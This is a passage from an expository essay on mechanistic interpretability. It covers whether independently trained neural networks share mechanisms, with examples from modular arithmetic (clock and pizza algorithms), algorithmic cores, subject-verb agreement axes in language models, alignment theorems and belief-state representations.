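Reordering the numbers can reveal real structure. Networks trained on modular multiplication had seemed to need nearly every frequency, but *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to analysing the numbers in their usual order. Modulo 7, successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying the numbers therefore amounts to adding their exponents. Analysing the numbers by exponent showed that the embeddings used only a few frequencies.

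The proposed common algorithm uses a number of random frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus. For each frequency, neurons respond to different approximate cosets that contain the answer, and the network adds up their outputs. McCracken and colleagues compare the algorithm to a standard method for searching a graph, which is the same method whether the program stores its data in a list or a queue.

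Tests of the description covered networks with one to four layers, with constant attention, ordinary attention or none, and with prime and composite moduli. In many of these settings, replacing every neuron with its fitted waves left accuracy at 100%. In the first layer, one wave in a plus one wave in b was nearly always enough. Deeper layers of transformers also needed waves in a + b, while networks without attention did not need them.

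The abstraction leaves out which frequencies a network uses, how many neurons each frequency has, how the network combines a with b, and whether its scores depend on a − b. Ignoring the choice of frequency is reasonable. He et al. showed that a neuron's random starting weights largely decide which frequency it ends up with, so two runs of the same design will often use different frequencies.

But an approximate coset can be a run of any length, so every wave is positive on at least one. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem about neurons and approximate cosets holds for any neuron that follows a wave. The theorem therefore adds little evidence for the shared algorithm, and most of the evidence comes from the experiments showing that neurons do follow waves.

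The comparison with the Chinese Remainder Theorem is also loose. In the theorem, each remainder leaves several possible answers, and only the combined remainders identify the right one. With a prime modulus, a single clock frequency gives the right answer the highest score. Further frequencies only increase its lead, so they are more like repeated votes than separate parts of the problem.

### Discs and doughnuts

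*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) compares the networks by the shape their neurons' inputs form. In the first layer, the input to a neuron is approximately cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ), before the neuron applies max(0, x). If φ = ψ in each neuron at a given frequency, those neurons depend on only two quantities, cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb. These are twice the coordinates of the midpoint used in the pizza algorithm, so the inputs fill a disc. If φ and ψ vary independently across neurons, the neurons depend on cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb separately, and the inputs lie on a *torus*, the surface of a doughnut.

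Researchers downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released, and found discs in both. In each network, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation at the frequency examined. The researchers then trained 703 networks of each of four designs and recorded which pair of inputs activated each neuron most strongly. They compared the distributions of these pairs using a measure that is zero when two distributions are identical. The two attention designs differed by only 0.03. A third design, which places the two embeddings side by side, learned a torus and differed from each attention design by at least 0.17.

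Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the pure clock does not arise in practice. This contradicts Zhong's version of the clock, in which attention has already added the angles before the neurons act. It conflicts less with Nanda's version, in which the attention layer and the neurons do the multiplication together. Nanda and colleagues read cos(w(a+b)) from the neurons' outputs, while the disc describes their inputs, so both findings can be right.

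The side-by-side design also casts doubt on Zhong's two tests, because it has no attention yet scored as an extreme clock on both. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues infer that the tests mainly detect whether the neurons' two phases differ. The networks in Sager's experiments fit this explanation. They received their two numbers side by side and had no attention, and their distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990, higher than that of Zhong's original clock.

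The two attention designs still differed strongly in gradient symmetricity, with a separation of 0.775 on the same kind of measure, although individual networks overlapped. In networks with ordinary attention, some first-layer neurons also contained a wave in a + b, so attention performs a little of the multiplication. The evidence therefore supports a shared first-layer structure that ordinary attention modifies somewhat.

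### At which level are the networks the same?

All the networks with single-frequency neurons follow the same broad plan. They represent each number by its position on several circles, for each circle produce a wave in c that peaks at a + b, and add the waves. Clocks and pizzas share a strategy at this level of detail, and the remaining disagreement is about how much detail a strategy should include.

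The dependence on a − b is worth including for the same reason that particle speeds were for the checkerboard and striped rules. It helps predict which sums a network will get wrong if it loses some of its circles. But the dependence varies by degree, because phases can match more or less closely and a doubled frequency can cancel part of it, so "clock" and "pizza" are better treated as the ends of a range than as two equivalence classes.

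Networks can follow the same broad plan but implement it differently. Sager and colleagues trained networks with 256 neurons in the first layer and changed how the learning signal was shared among those neurons. The effective number of neurons in use rose from about 154 in one group of networks to 254 in the other, but both groups still relied on waves and neither switched to the pizza algorithm. The clock formula explained only 42% to 57% of the variation in the two groups' scores, although on its own it classified every unseen sum correctly. The networks with fewer active neurons later learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using neurons that had been nearly idle. The networks with more active neurons performed better after some neurons were deleted. Spare neurons therefore affect what a network can learn next, much as unused gates affected what the logic circuits could evolve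 into.

The abstract account's best-known prediction is that the number of frequencies should grow with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues proved that m random frequencies give the right answer a lead of more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

where n is the modulus. For an even chance of a lead greater than a tenth of m, four frequencies are enough when n = 59, and eight when n = 5,900. The number of frequencies in trained networks did grow roughly in this way. However, the proof starts from a sum of cos(w(a+b−c)) over random frequencies, which is the clock's formula, and doesn't use cosets. The detailed account could have made the same prediction. It also has an exception, since networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learn about n/2 frequencies, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

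The coset description makes a more distinctive prediction, that networks will prefer frequencies that share a factor with the modulus and so give exact cosets. Nothing in the clock or pizza formulas favours these frequencies. With modulus 66, all the designs that McCracken and colleagues tested preferred them, which is the best evidence that the coset description adds something to those formulas. But networks often learned only one such frequency alongside others that gave no exact cosets, so they were not carrying out the Chinese Remainder Theorem itself.

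The detailed accounts predict results that the coset description alone gives no reason to expect. The integral explains why a trained network still works when x² replaces max(0, x) but fails with x³, and the algebra for x² gives the positions and heights of the false peaks.

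## Whether independently trained networks share a mechanism

The researchers who compared clocks with pizzas had to guess a formula and then look for it inside each network. Few tasks are simple enough for that. Schiffman instead used an automatic method that finds the part of a network's activity a task depends on and compares it across separately trained networks. If the same parts recur, we can learn about the other networks by analyzing one. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists representations shared across models as one sign that such a theory is emerging.

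Other results seem to support the opposite conclusion. Many explanations can fit one network, and two networks can compute the same function with very different internal activity. Much of this apparent conflict arises because researchers use different criteria for sameness, though some of it is real.

### Extracting a core

For each input, a layer of a network produces a list of numbers, 64 of them in Schiffman's smallest transformers. The list is a point in a 64-dimensional space, and most directions in that space may have nothing to do with the task. To find the ones that matter, Schiffman adapted the Kalman decomposition, which isolates the part of a linear system that both responds to the input and affects the output. Transformers aren't linear, so the method estimates both properties from examples:

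1. Run the network on many inputs and record the layer's activity, to find the directions in which it varies.
2. For each input, calculate how much a small change in each direction would alter the output.
3. Rank the directions by the two measures combined and keep the top few. Together they span the *algorithmic core*.

Suppose a layer has only three numbers. The first varies widely, but no later layer uses it. The second strongly affects the output but has the same value for every input. The third varies a little and affects the output. Only the third belongs in the core, although a search for the largest variation would pick the first.

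Two ablations then test the core. The core is *sufficient* if the network still performs well when everything else is deleted, and *necessary* if performance drops to about chance when only the core is deleted.

### Three networks and four symbols

Schiffman trained three one-layer transformers, starting from different random weights, to predict the next symbol in a sequence built from four symbols. Each symbol repeats with probability 0.75 and is otherwise followed by the next one in a fixed cycle, so the best possible predictor is right 75% of the time. All three networks reached 74.8%, and their weights were almost completely unrelated.

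Each network had a three-dimensional core. Keeping only the core left accuracy at 74.8%, and deleting it reduced accuracy to between 24% and 26%. The cores were nearly perpendicular, as two random three-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space would be, but they matched closely after a linear change of coordinates. Schiffman measured the match with *canonical correlations*, which compare the best-matching combination of numbers from each network, then the next best, and so on. The three correlations were 0.999, 0.999 and between 0.93 and 0.96.

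Schiffman also fitted a matrix that predicts a core's state from its state one symbol earlier. The matrix's eigenvalues were 0.75 ± 0.25i and about 0.5, the same as those of the process that generated the symbols.

These matches are less surprising than they look. The best prediction here depends only on the current symbol, so a core needs to hold only four points. A linear map plus a shift can turn any four points in three dimensions into any other four, unless the points lie in a single plane. The eigenvalues are then fixed too, because they describe how one symbol follows another in the data. The experiment shows that each core holds a clean record of the current symbol and that the network depends on it, but not that the networks process the symbol by the same steps.

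Schiffman's control experiments on 12 networks show that a high correlation can mean little. Even random three-dimensional subspaces had first and second correlations of 0.89 and 0.65. Only the third correlation clearly distinguished the cores, at 0.95 compared with 0.16 for the random subspaces. Schiffman also searched for the directions that matched best across networks and found them neither sufficient nor necessary. Linear alignment can show that two networks hold the same information in interchangeable forms, but showing that they use it requires an ablation.

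### The same rotation at different frequencies

Three transformers trained on addition modulo 53 gave a more informative result. For each answer c, Schiffman averaged the core's activity over all the sums with that answer, then fitted a matrix that turns the average for c into the average for c + 1. Once the networks had grokked the task, many of the matrix's eigenvalues lay on the unit circle, so adding 1 rotates the activity. Schiffman found this without first proposing a circular formula.

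The three networks rotated at different frequencies. A rotation of frequency k has eigenvalues e^(±2πik/53), so the networks' eigenvalues differ. Minimal linear systems with identical behaviour must have identical eigenvalues, so these networks are not equivalent by that standard. They give the same answers but assign different scores to wrong answers. They share a mechanism only if it is described as rotation without specifying the frequency.

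Continued training changed the mechanism without changing the answers. With weight decay left on, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to 50, and the networks approached the maximum of 26 frequencies. With weight decay switched off after grokking, the cores stayed compact. Schiffman attributes the growth to weight decay's penalty on the sum of squared weights, which favours many small contributions over one large one. If the right answer needs a total lead of 1, a single contribution of 1 adds 1² = 1 to the penalty, while ten contributions of 0.1 add 10 × 0.1² = 0.1.

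The number of dimensions sufficient for the task stayed about the same, but the number that had to be deleted to stop the network from performing the task rose sharply. Long training should also make separate runs more alike in which frequencies they use, since networks that use nearly all of them can't differ much.

### One axis in six language models

Schiffman then looked for cores in six language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters: LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and three sizes of GPT-2. The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject after phrases such as "The key to the cabinets". The score in the table is the probability that a model favours plural verbs more strongly after a plural subject than after a singular one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 is completely reversed.

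| Change to the model | Score across the six models |
|---|---|
| None | 0.81 to 0.93 |
| Keep only the core | 0.92 to 1.00 |
| Delete the core | 0.10 to 0.24 |
| Reverse the core | 0.02 to 0.09 |

In every model the core was a single axis in a late layer. Reversing the axis lowered one model's probability of "is" after "The key next to the cabinets" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised its probability of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. It also caused agreement errors in free text, such as "all men is created equal".

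Deleting the axis pushed scores well below chance, so the models still had some information about grammatical number, but it led to wrong answers. The models were probably matching the verb to the second noun in each test phrase, which had the opposite number to the subject.

Positions along the axis correlated at 0.92 to 0.97 among the GPT-2 models and 0.62 to 0.94 between model families. Much of this correlation is unavoidable, because any two models that separate singular from plural will partly agree. The correlations stayed positive after Schiffman removed the effect of both nouns' number, which is better evidence of a shared scale.

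Successful steering along one axis doesn't show that only that axis would work. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* proves that many different interventions can have indistinguishable effects, and reports that directions at right angles to a steering vector worked nearly as well. The deletion test is stronger evidence, because deleting the axis should have left agreement intact if another direction could carry the subject's number by itself.

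A second task had more than one step. In "When Ann and Tom went home, Tom gave a key to", a model has to detect that Tom appears twice and answer "Ann". A core at the last word was sufficient for the task, but deleting it reduced performance only a little. Performance fell close to chance only when Schiffman also deleted a second core, at the repeated name.

Schiffman fitted a linear map from the core at the repeated name to the core at the last word, then used it to predict how changes in the first core would change the second. A model's own map predicted 77% of the change on average. Another model's map predicted 60% when translated into the first model's coordinates, and none when the translation was scrambled. This is the strongest evidence in the paper for a shared strategy, because the test compares how one stage affects the next, not just what each stage contains.

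### Many explanations of one network

Méloux and colleagues used the tiny exclusive-or networks described earlier to ask whether a single network has a single explanation. They found 85 working sub-networks, each of which could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, giving about 45,500 explanations in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm. They assigned its intermediate values to groups of neurons and tested each assignment by swapping activity between runs. For the formula (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b), for example, an assignment might say that certain neurons carry the value of "a AND b". The network outputs 1 for the input (1, 0). If we replace those neurons' activity with their activity for (1, 1), the output should change to 0 according to the formula. An assignment passed if the network's output matched the formula for every such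 swap, and 159 assignments passed.

This is compatible with Schiffman's results, because two identical networks would each have all 45,500 explanations and still share a mechanism. A core also identifies only which activity matters, not which logic gates, if any, the neurons implement, so it leaves open most of what Méloux and colleagues counted. Redundancy contributes to both results. If several sub-networks can each perform the task, each is sufficient but not necessary, as with the last-word core in the two-name task.

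Méloux and colleagues don't insist that an explanation be unique. Several explanations may serve equally well if the goal is to predict and control a network, but if understanding requires a single explanation, the usual tests are too weak.

### Comparing explanations through their implementations

If a network has thousands of explanations, comparing one explanation of network A with one of network B tells us little. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, proposed comparing sets of networks instead. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so they generate a sample by altering parts of a network that its circuit for the task doesn't use:

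1. Make variants of networks A and B.
2. Check whether A's activity is closer to that of its own variant than to B's, where "closer" means that a linear map converts one into the other with less error.
3. Do the same for B.
4. Repeat n times and let s be the number of comparisons in which the network's own variant was closer. The *congruity* is 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If A and B share an interpretation, each should be closer to its own variant about half the time, so s/n and the congruity are both about 1. If each is always closer to its own variant, s/n is 2 and the congruity is 0. A congruity of 1 doesn't always indicate a shared interpretation, because the formula also gives 1 if A is always closer to its own variant and B never is. That could happen if the alterations disturb B much more than A.

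Sun and Toneva first tested the method on networks whose mechanisms they already knew. They wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once, and built 100 transformers for each program. Four of the programs sort the list and two look for duplicates. Congruity was high between networks built from the same program. It averaged 0.43 between networks built from different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and duplicate-finding networks, so the measure can also detect partial similarity.

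They then applied it to the two-name task. Average congruity was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family of language models and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but only 0.13 between the two families. Earlier researchers had already found different circuits in them.

A high score between separately trained models is more convincing than a low one, because the method may be biased towards finding differences. Variants of a single trained model may resemble it more than a separately trained model that uses the same strategy does. The method also requires someone to identify a circuit first, and Méloux and colleagues showed that there may be many to choose from.

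Sun and Toneva also proved bounds that relate similar activity to similar interpretations, but the bounds weaken as the interpretation becomes more abstract. A description that specifies every weight has only one implementation, while any network that can do the task implements "gives the right answer." We can infer little from similar activity about whether two networks share an interpretation that abstract.

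### When solutions have to match

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) proved in *Contravariance Theory* that some networks can't differ much. They call two layers *weakly aligned* if a linear map plus a shift turns the activity of one into that of the other, and *strongly aligned* if their individual units also match, apart from scale.

Their first theorem shows when weak alignment implies strong alignment. Suppose one network's units receive the values x and y, and another's receive x + y and x − y. A linear map converts either pair into the other, so the layers are weakly aligned. Each unit then outputs max(0, z), where z is the value it received, which creates a crease in the output wherever z is zero. The first network has creases along the lines x = 0 and y = 0, and the second has them along the diagonals. No linear map of the outputs can move a crease, so the outputs can't be weakly aligned. If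 two networks are weakly aligned both before and after this step, their creases must coincide, so the units that make those creases must match too.

The theorem covers only units that the task *uses*, meaning that inputs fall on both sides of the unit's crease and the next layer reads its output. If every solution needs at least m used units in a layer of d units, at least m/d of the units must match. For example, if m is 60 and d is 100, at least 60% must match. Yamins and Nayebi use m to measure how hard a task is.

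The second result, which they call *zippering*, assumes weak alignment only at the final layer. If every layer is minimal, with no redundant units, the units must also match in the earlier layers, layer by layer back through the network. The exceptions occupy zero volume in the space of possible weights. In transformers, the unit-by-unit match applies inside the components of each layer, while the running total passed between layers need only align weakly.

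Real networks never match exactly, so Yamins and Nayebi also proved an approximate version, in which the possible error can grow at each step backwards. Suppose the final mismatch is 0.1, each of four steps can triple it, and we require 90% accuracy from 1,000 units. The upper limit on the fraction of mismatched units is then 0.1² × 3⁸ / (0.1² × 1,000), or about 6.6, which guarantees nothing because a fraction of the units can't exceed 1. If the error did not grow, the limit would be 0.1%. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated how much the error can grow in real networks.

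Correct answers are not enough for the theorem to apply, as modular addition shows. Two networks with different frequencies both get every sum right, but no linear map turns one network's scores into the other's, because waves of different frequencies are independent. The networks are therefore not weakly aligned, even at the last layer. They also have more frequencies than they need.

Yamins and Nayebi also assume that training doesn't steer networks towards the rare exceptions. They see no reason it should, but leave the question open. They cite experiments to support their wider view, in which harder tasks made the dynamics of recurrent networks more alike from run to run, even as the weights became more different.

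### Equal function without similar representation

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out every solution for a two-layer linear network. The network multiplies its input by a matrix W₁ to get the hidden activity, then multiplies that by W₂ to get the output. As in the linear gene networks, any invertible matrix Q gives an equivalent network, with weights QW₁ and W₂Q⁻¹, so the hidden activity can vary widely without changing the output.

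For example, take two networks that both reproduce their input exactly:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden activity for the input (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Hidden activity for the input (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.9, 0.1) |
| W₂ | [[1, 0], [0, 1]] | [[1, −9], [0, 10]] |
| Sum of all squared weights | 4 | About 184 |

The two inputs are at right angles in the first network's hidden layer and point in almost the same direction in the second's. Someone who compared the networks by which inputs they represent as similar would conclude that they work differently, even though there is a perfect linear map between the hidden layers.

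The networks compute the same function, so they respond identically to errors in the input, but they respond differently to small random errors in the weights. In this example, the expected squared error in the output is proportional to the sum of squared weights, so it is about 46 times larger for the second network. Braun and colleagues proved that the solutions least sensitive to such errors have hidden layers that differ only by a rotation or reflection, apart from how they treat inputs unlike any in the training data. Solutions that merely have low error on new examples can have hidden layers that differ in other ways.

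This fits Yamins and Nayebi's theorems, which depend on creases to determine the units. But Braun and colleagues also extended their own work to networks with creases. In one network of 1,024 units, they rearranged the activity for 1,024 images of handwritten digits to form a picture of two elephants, without changing any label the network predicted on the training set. They also added idle units and duplicated others without changing the output. The theorems exclude such additions by requiring minimal networks.

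However, "minimal" in this work can mean either small total weight or few parts, and a network can move towards one while moving away from the other. Training with weight decay favours small weights. In Braun's linear networks, this leads to closely matching representations, but in Schiffman's experiments it produced many more frequencies than the task needed.

### States that any good predictor needs

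Computational mechanics, the framework behind the particle analysis of cellular automata, predicts what networks should share. A perfect predictor must distinguish any two pasts that imply different futures. If a hidden process generates the data, the predictor can do this by tracking a *belief state*, the probability of each hidden state given everything seen so far. Pasts that lead to the same belief state imply the same future, so they belong to the same causal state.

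One simple source repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. An observer who starts at an unknown point gives each of the three positions a probability of 1/3, so the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. After seeing "10", the observer knows the next symbol is either the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, again with equal chance. If it is a 0, a 1 must follow, whereas from the starting belief state a 1 would follow a 0 only two-thirds of the time. The two belief states therefore give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for the one after.

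In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained transformers on sources like this and looked for belief states in the *residual stream*, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. For one source with three hidden states, the belief states form a fractal, and a linear map from the 64 numbers in the stream reproduced it. The fractal appeared gradually during training. A map fitted on 20% of the data still reproduced it on the rest, but the fractal vanished when the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs.

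A second source had 36 belief states, many with the same next-symbol prediction. Distances between the transformer's internal states matched distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-symbol predictions. The researchers found these states only by combining the activity of all the layers, so the last layer may discard distinctions that aren't needed to predict the next symbol.

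In Schiffman's four-symbol task, the current symbol reveals the hidden state completely. The belief states are therefore four separate points, which span three dimensions, the same number as the cores have. The theory could have predicted that number before anyone trained a network.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) later tested a more complicated case by combining five independent sources into a single stream of 432 symbols. Tracking every combination of beliefs jointly would take 242 dimensions, but tracking the sources separately takes only two each, or ten in all. The transformers used about ten, and larger ones with room for all 242 gave similar results. When the sources were not quite independent, networks still represented the beliefs separately at first and only later added dimensions that improved their predictions. Such a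 tendency would make separate training runs more alike than the task alone requires.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a test on text closer to real language, with eight hidden states planted in it. A linear map could recover an ideal observer's beliefs from the trained model, but R² was only about 0.08 higher than for a control model that had seen the eight states just as often. The researchers attribute this difference to the trained model's knowledge of how each state constrains the next.

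A linear map shows that the belief states are present, but not whether the network uses them or how it computes them. Two networks could compute the same belief states through different steps, just as the two exclusive-or circuits compute the same output differently.

### Where the results conflict

Many of these findings are compatible because they apply different tests to different pairs of networks:

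| Networks | Same answers | Linear map between hidden activity | Same units or circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schiffman's four-symbol transformers | Yes | Yes, between cores | Not compared |
| Modular-addition networks with different frequencies | Yes | Only for frequencies they share | No |
| The two linear networks in the example | Yes | Yes | No |
| GPT-2 and Pythia on the two-name task | Mostly | Poorer than within each family | No |

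Researchers disagree about how close trained networks come to being minimal. Yamins and Nayebi suspect that large models use a large share of their units, because making models bigger still improves them. Schiffman's growing cores and the 85 working sub-networks in one exclusive-or network suggest a lot of redundancy, but those are small networks with easy tasks, where the theory predicts the most redundancy. Retraining large models with narrower and narrower layers until they fail would give a rough estimate of how many units a hard task needs.

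The two-name task may be another example. Schiffman's borrowed maps suggest that six models from four families handle it in a similar way, while Sun and Toneva found a sharp difference between GPT-2 and Pythia. Both results could be right, because Pythia was not among Schiffman's six models. Borrowing a map between GPT-2 and Pythia would test this directly. If it worked, the two families would share the broad steps and differ only in the circuits that carry them out.
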